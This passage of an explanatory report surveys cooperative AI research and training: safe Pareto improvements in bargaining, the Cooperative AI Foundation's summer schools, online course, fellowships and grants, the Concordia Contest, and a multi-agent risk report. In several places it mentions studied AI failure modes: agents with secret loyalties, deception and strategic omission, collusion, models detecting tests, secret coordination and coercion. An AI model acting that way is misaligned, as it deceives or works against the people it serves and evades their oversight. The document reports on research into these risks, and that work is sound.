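| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last column is the same as the first, so Alice and Bob face the same problem with new labels and should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5. Nothing changes in the other three cases, so the countries don't have to estimate how likely war was.

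The size of the gain depends on how likely each expert is to demand the desert. In the symmetric equilibrium of the game with armies, each expert demands it one time in six, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.83 to 1. If each expert demands it half the time, the payoff rises from −0.5 to 1.

The false payoffs are necessary. If Alice and Bob acted on the real payoffs without armies, each would do better to demand, whatever the other did, so both would demand and get 1. This is a decent result but not a safe improvement, because Alice might otherwise have won 2 for her country. For the same reason, Aliceland might refuse a simple agreement to share the desert if it expected Alice to outbargain Bob. The new instructions preserve each side's bargaining position and remove only the harm from a clash.

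Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, since a country that secretly armed against an unarmed rival would get 5. The argument also depends on two assumptions about the experts. They ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and payoff scale. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak. The second seems less likely to hold if Alice cares more about her country than about her instructions, because she knows that an unarmed clash is harmless and may make bolder demands.

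In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) take up this problem by studying promises that others can check afterwards. They do so because making an agent's false payoffs credible seems to require a close view of how the agent decides, which is unattainable when people with a stake in the result make the decision in their own minds.

In one of their examples, two countries dispute a seaway. If each claims only the disputed part, they get 2 each if they negotiate, 5 and 0 if only one sends its navy, and −10 each if both do. If both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. The total payoff would then be 7 instead of 5, but neither country would claim the whole seaway on its own initiative.

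To capture that gain, the countries first play a "token game", in which each writes down a choice and they reveal the choices together. Beforehand, they promise to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each combination of choices. With suitable lotteries, every default payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2 on average, so 5 stays 5, 2 becomes 3.2, and 0 becomes 2. The −10 from a naval clash becomes −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of negotiation or war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table lists −5.5 for this payoff, which doesn't fit their formula.

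In the token game, the countries can play for themselves, with their real preferences, and anyone can see whether they carried out the lottery's result. But because the players respond to real payoffs, a clash must still harm them. The game reduces the expected damage from a clash, whereas the false payoffs for Alice and Bob remove war altogether.

### The projects in Toronto

Team projects took up the second half of the Toronto school. Everyone at Marlow had also joined a team, but projects were a smaller part of the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) describes how teams wrote research proposals, with a workshop by Tilli on how a project leads to real-world change and an exercise in finding weaknesses. One proposal was to study how AI systems with secret loyalties might behave among other agents, and another was to study how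 well language models can infer a person's preferences when voting on that person's behalf.

Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won the prize for best project. They asked whether changing what two agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement when the agents bargain once with imperfect information. This would be a third approach, since Oesterheld and Conitzer change the agents' options and goals, and the token game changes the consequences of their choices. It may be harder to make safe. An agent that learns its opponent is desperate for a deal will probably ask for more, and the two assumptions above don't guarantee how agents will play once their information changes.

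The winning team produced a proposal rather than a result. Sauerberg had already written "Promises Made, Promises Kept" with Oesterheld, and his poster on it was a runner-up for the poster prize. The winning project is therefore better evidence of how advanced some participants now are when they arrive than of how much the school taught them.

### Evidence of an effect

The foundation reported that 74% of participants at Santa Cruz felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI because of the school. That would be 34 people if all 46 answered.

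The figure suggests that the school probably appealed to most participants, but it doesn't measure how many entered the field because of it. People tend to be generous about an event they have just enjoyed, and a rise in motivation need not lead to a job. The foundation had also selected participants partly for their motivation, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have entered the field anyway. Selection could also make the figure too low, since people who were already fully committed could not report an increase.

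The foundation has had many more applicants than places, so it could compare the careers of people it narrowly accepted with those of people it narrowly rejected. This comparison would take time. Tilli (2025) acknowledges in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable impact, and that its early reporting therefore concentrates on activities.

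*Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of what participants may gain. Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral student, describes presenting a poster on how groups of AI agents recover from disruption. Chacon-Chamorro also worked with a team on how to measure truthfulness, focusing on what agents leave out. An agent may omit a fact to gain an advantage, for safety reasons or by accident, so an evaluator has to detect the omission and then work out why it happened. Chacon-Chamorro valued the community most, and went home with new collaborations and ideas for the doctorate. This is one enthusiastic account, written within days of the school by someone who already had a paper in the field. For a participant like that, the main benefit was probably meeting other researchers, which the survey question about motivation would largely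 not measure.

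## The online course, the reading and the paid routes into research, 2024 to 2026

People not yet ready for the summer school can start with an online course. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, it lasts eight weeks and takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion with someone who works in the field. Participants need little prior knowledge but should have some experience in beneficial AI and be comfortable reading academic papers. Past participants include an economics PhD student, a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a computer science lecturer. The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August. The Toronto summer school took place midway through it, so the course could only prepare people for a later school.

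### The eight topics

The foundation publishes its curriculum, so people can also work through it alone. The required material takes about 27 hours.

| Topic | Required time | One of the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is cooperative AI? | 1 h 35 min | Define the field in your own words |
| 2. Mixed-motive settings | 2 h | Rank six situations, from warehouse robots to people fishing in one lake, by how cooperative they are |
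| 3. Large and complex systems | 3 h 45 min | Propose three measures that could have limited a failure such as the 2010 stock market "flash crash" |
| 4. Cooperative agents | 4 h 30 min | Write rules that would encourage an AI agent to cooperate |
| 5. Cooperative infrastructure | 4 h 30 min | Rewrite the Prisoner's Dilemma for criminals whose community punishes informers |
| 6. AI for human cooperation | 3 h 30 min | Explain why Pol.is, a tool for mapping opinions, doesn't allow direct replies |
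| 7. Back-fire risks | 3 h 15 min | Look for earlier readings whose research could do harm |
| 8. Prioritisation | 4 h 15 min | Start a personal research agenda |

The foundation's *1 What is Cooperative AI?* begins with why alignment may not be enough to keep AI systems safe when many of them interact. The next topic, *2 Mixed Motive Settings*, explains why the field concentrates on mixed motives. Students read about Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, and look for behaviour that is unusual in such a setting. The topic describes current language models as accommodating and not very strategic, but expects companies to want agents that are harder to exploit. Another exercise asks why the field might not focus on roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars, although Dafoe and colleagues took one of their main examples from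 traffic in 2020. The course's suggested answer is that companies already have commercial reasons to make agents work well where interests mostly agree.

Game theory suits interactions between a few agents with a lot at stake. The foundation's *3 Large and Complex Systems of Agents* uses complex systems theory for very large numbers of small interactions. This is the study of feedback loops and other patterns that no single part of a system produces. The readings include Noam Kolt's work on the lessons of complexity theory for AI governance, and *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper on markets made up of AI agents.

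The topic on agents introduces opponent shaping, which means choosing a strategy for its effect on what another agent learns. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 for going together to their favourite, 1 for going together to the other concert, and 0 for going alone. If the Stravinsky fan always chooses Stravinsky, a friend who learns from experience gets nothing for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too. The Stravinsky fan then gets 2 and the Bach fan 1. Both do better than in the equilibrium where each picks their favourite two times in three, which gives each 0.67 on average. But if both friends try to shape each other and keep choosing their own favourite, both get 0.

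The foundation's *5 Cooperative Infrastructure* covers mechanism design, contracts, social norms and ways of identifying AI agents. In the exercise about informers, using the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, defecting gains a player 0.5 whatever the other does, so a penalty above 0.5 makes silence the better choice.

In an optional exercise, students show that a voting rule for three candidates, A, B and C, can reward dishonesty. A candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, and the earlier letter wins a tie. Suppose two voters prefer B, then A, then C, and the third prefers A, then B, then C. If all three vote honestly, B wins by 5 points to 4. If the third voter ranks B last instead, A and B tie on 4 points and A wins.

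In the foundation's *6 AI for Human Cooperation*, students read about the AI Economist, a system that learned to design tax policy while simulated taxpayers learned to respond. They also study Taiwan's use of Pol.is to involve citizens in making laws. *7 Back-fire Risks* returns to the downsides discussed in the 2020 paper and adds differential technology development, which means developing technologies that improve safety before those that increase risk, such as seat belts before fast cars. The foundation admits that nobody has yet worked out what this would mean for cooperative AI.

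### How the reading changed

The 2020 paper is no longer the course's main text. Students must read its section on institutions, which takes half an hour, but its sections on understanding, communication and commitment are optional. The foundation's *4 Cooperative Agents* warns that the paper is quite technical and mostly lists citations. By contrast, topics 2, 3, 7 and 8 include more than two and a half hours of required reading from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report the foundation published in February 2025.

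The course has also grown. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Course* (2024) lists five main sessions and three optional background sessions. Game theory was optional then, and no session dealt mainly with large systems of agents or with choosing research problems.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when sellers fix prices. The report has 44 authors, including Hughes, Larson and Leibo from the 2020 paper.

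Hammond and colleagues then describe seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents have private information, which can lead to deception or failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who interacts with whom, can greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
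- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other can create feedback loops and become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make believable promises, or may use commitments to make threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can develop goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can use many agents together, and a security failure can spread from one agent to others.

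Dafoe and colleagues organised their agenda around what parties need in order to cooperate, whereas Hammond and colleagues start from what can go wrong. Understanding and communication now come mostly under information asymmetries. Commitment still has its own heading, and institutions appear mainly as a remedy. The other five factors have no direct equivalent among the four capabilities in the 2020 agenda. Collusion, which Dafoe and colleagues discussed as a possible downside of success, is now one of the three main failures. Hammond and colleagues barely discuss the benefits of cooperation, as they acknowledge.

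The new list fits a world where companies deploy many agents, and it gives newcomers more specific problems to work on. It is less useful for deciding which problem matters most. Hammond and colleagues say the factors may overlap and that researchers still need new methods to find out how likely and severe the risks are.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

In November 2025, Tilli proposed studying these risks one agent at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives Tilli's case against relying on more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Simple games don't resemble real deployments, and in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models respond differently to changes in wording that shouldn't matter, their training data probably included the classic games, and they may detect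 that they are being tested. A model that is bad at pursuing its goals may also look cooperative only because it failed to exploit its partner.

Tilli suggests studying separate properties of agents, asking how each one affects the outcome of interactions and to what extent a given agent has it. The list of properties came out of a workshop at the foundation's 2025 retreat and has five groups: basic motivations, modelling oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategy. Many entries can refer either to a capability (what an agent can do) or to a propensity (what it tends to do). For example, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so.

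The 2020 paper listed mainly capabilities. Tilli adds altruism, spite, patience and alignment, although Dafoe and colleagues had wanted the field to take agents' fundamental preferences as given. Tilli is right to include them, because players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who care too little about future rounds will defect no matter how well they understand each other.

Tilli worries that results from studying properties separately could become useless if researchers later find they defined a property badly, and still wants simulations to check predictions. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, includes properties that appear only when an agent deals with others, so researchers will still have to put agents together to study those.

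The distinction between capabilities and propensities also affects who gets funding. The foundation made both high priorities in its 2025 call for grants. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that the same tendency, such as readiness to punish, can support cooperation in one context and cause conflict in another.

### The Concordia Contest

The foundation had already tried a richer test than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In autumn 2024 it ran a contest with Google DeepMind and several universities as part of NeurIPS, mainly to build a community of researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and that 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Every team used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams with more money couldn't buy a better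 one. They wrote code around the model to handle tasks such as memory and calculation. The top three entrants each worked alone.

The agents lived in text-based worlds, where a "game master" program described events and decided what happened when an agent tried to act. There were five settings:

- Friends with different tastes chose which pub to visit, and a pub could close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggled over prices.
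- Workers decided whether to strike. A large enough strike would raise everyone's wages, but each worker earned more that day by staying at work.
- Two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show played games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with time to talk beforehand.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, tested whether agents could cooperate in unfamiliar situations with unfamiliar partners, using 14 scenarios that the competing teams hadn't seen. In "resident" scenarios, copies of a team's agent formed the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when different agents were present. In "visitor" scenarios, a single copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents and had to work out their conventions. The organisers designed most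 scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains that others shared. They ranked the agents with Elo, a rating system best known from chess, because random variations between scenarios made raw scores hard to compare.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline that simply tried to act rationally, though the foundation reports on its own page that 15 submissions beat the best baseline. The two counts probably differ because Smith and colleagues included only statistically clear improvements.

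Smith and colleagues also labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. These estimates are uncertain because five settings allow few comparisons. Every setting except haggling had the persuasion label, so the apparent effect of persuasion may partly reflect something else that made haggling easier.

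The low average is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. Because cooperating usually benefited the agent itself, a selfish agent that noticed this could have scored well. The contest therefore tested agents' ability to cooperate more than their willingness to do so when cheating would benefit them.

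### The PhD fellowship

The foundation's support for doctoral students lasts longer than a contest, but it has become less generous for those who need money for living costs. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications and 16 fellows for the first round, while Tilli's introduction to the impact report, published two months later, gives 150 applications. For the second round, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, a 35% increase, and 14 fellows. That increase is consistent with 177 applications in the first round, since a rise from 150 to 240 would be 60%. Using the figure of 177, the acceptance rate fell from about 9% to 6%.

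The 2026 fellows receive yearly budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, and invitations to the foundation's events. A few with the strongest applications became CAIF Scholars, who can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. Their subjects include how agents might coordinate secretly and how to build consensus between people who delegate decisions to AI.

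The foundation's Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship for 2027 is open to applications until 20 December 2026. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. It does not cover tuition fees or pay a living stipend, so fellows will generally need another source of income. Fellowships last one year, and fellows can apply to extend them. Applicants can be anywhere in the world, but must be enrolled in a PhD or plan to start one in 2027.

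Applicants submit a CV, a two-page proposal and a few short answers. The foundation judges how much the research would matter, whether the applicant can do it, whether someone else would soon do it anyway, and whether the research could cause harm. It generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person, and is much less likely to rate work highly if all the agents share the same goal.

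The rise in applications is evidence of interest, but it doesn't measure research output, because applicants submit a two-page proposal rather than a finished study and most don't get the fellowship. Better advertising or a general rise in interest in AI could also produce more applications. If fewer people apply for 2027, the loss of living stipends may explain the drop better than a loss of interest in the field. To measure output, the foundation would have to count the research that fellows complete and find out how much of it they would have done without the fellowship.

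Adding up the participants in each programme would overstate the number of people who have entered the field, because some took part in more than one. Three of the four winners of the project prize in Toronto became PhD fellows, Sauerberg in 2025 and Apinis and Agrawal in 2026. Emanuel Tewolde, a 2025 fellow, and Chacon-Chamorro, who attended the 2025 summer school, had both contributed to the Concordia Contest. Such overlap is still useful for building a community.

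### Cape Town and the research grants

The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised a three-month research fellowship, open to anyone from outstanding undergraduates to professors changing subject, with a stipend of $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights. AI Safety South Africa ran the fellowship, and the Cooperative AI Foundation provided money and research oversight. Mentors included Conitzer, Leibo and Jin.

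The programme ended in April 2026. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* puts the acceptance rate at about one in a hundred, which implies roughly 1,000 applicants for the programme's 10 places. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan and six countries outside Africa. Two of them built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views when deliberating with each other. Another developed a benchmark that tests whether agents share private information at appropriate times. Two 2025 PhD fellows helped run the programme, one as a research manager and the other as an assistant mentor.

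Established researchers can apply for grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which made new awards worth £657,000 in 2024, according to Tilli. The foundation has given New York University $150,974 to study how agents can adapt quickly to new teams, and Harvard $213,707 to study how AI could help humanitarian negotiators. The first grant on its early-career track went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University, so the track isn't only for recent PhD graduates. Hatz is developing ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce, a danger Dafoe and colleagues identified in 2020.

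In June 2026, the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered a much larger sum for research on large groups of AI agents belonging to different people or organisations. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects. The four research areas were realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, systems for identity and commitment, and methods of oversight. These areas follow the 2025 risk report much more closely than the 2020 agenda, and the foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names the report as one of three papers that inspired the call.

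The call offers up to $10 million, more than ten times what the foundation awarded in new grants in 2024. This funding is also better evidence of outside support than the foundation's original $15 million, since neither Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, nor ARIA helped to write the 2020 paper. Google DeepMind is hardly an outsider, since most of the paper's authors worked there. It also has a commercial interest in making the AI agents it develops safe to use. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

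### A new chief executive

While it was preparing to fund this work, the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised for its first chief executive. It explained in the advertisement that advanced agents were becoming part of society much sooner than people had expected, so its activities, research priorities and understanding of the field might have to change. It also wanted the new chief executive to find a wider range of funders.

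Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would start as the foundation's first CEO in October 2026. Goebelbecker previously worked on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Hadfield, who now chairs the trustees, wants the foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts". Hammond will probably continue to lead on the technical questions, because Goebelbecker's background is in strategy and public policy.

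The foundation plans to refresh its research priorities in 2027. Applicants for the 2027 PhD fellowship must therefore submit their proposals before they know the new priorities. That may not matter much to those who succeed, because the foundation considers any cooperation problem involving AI and lets fellows change their focus within the field.
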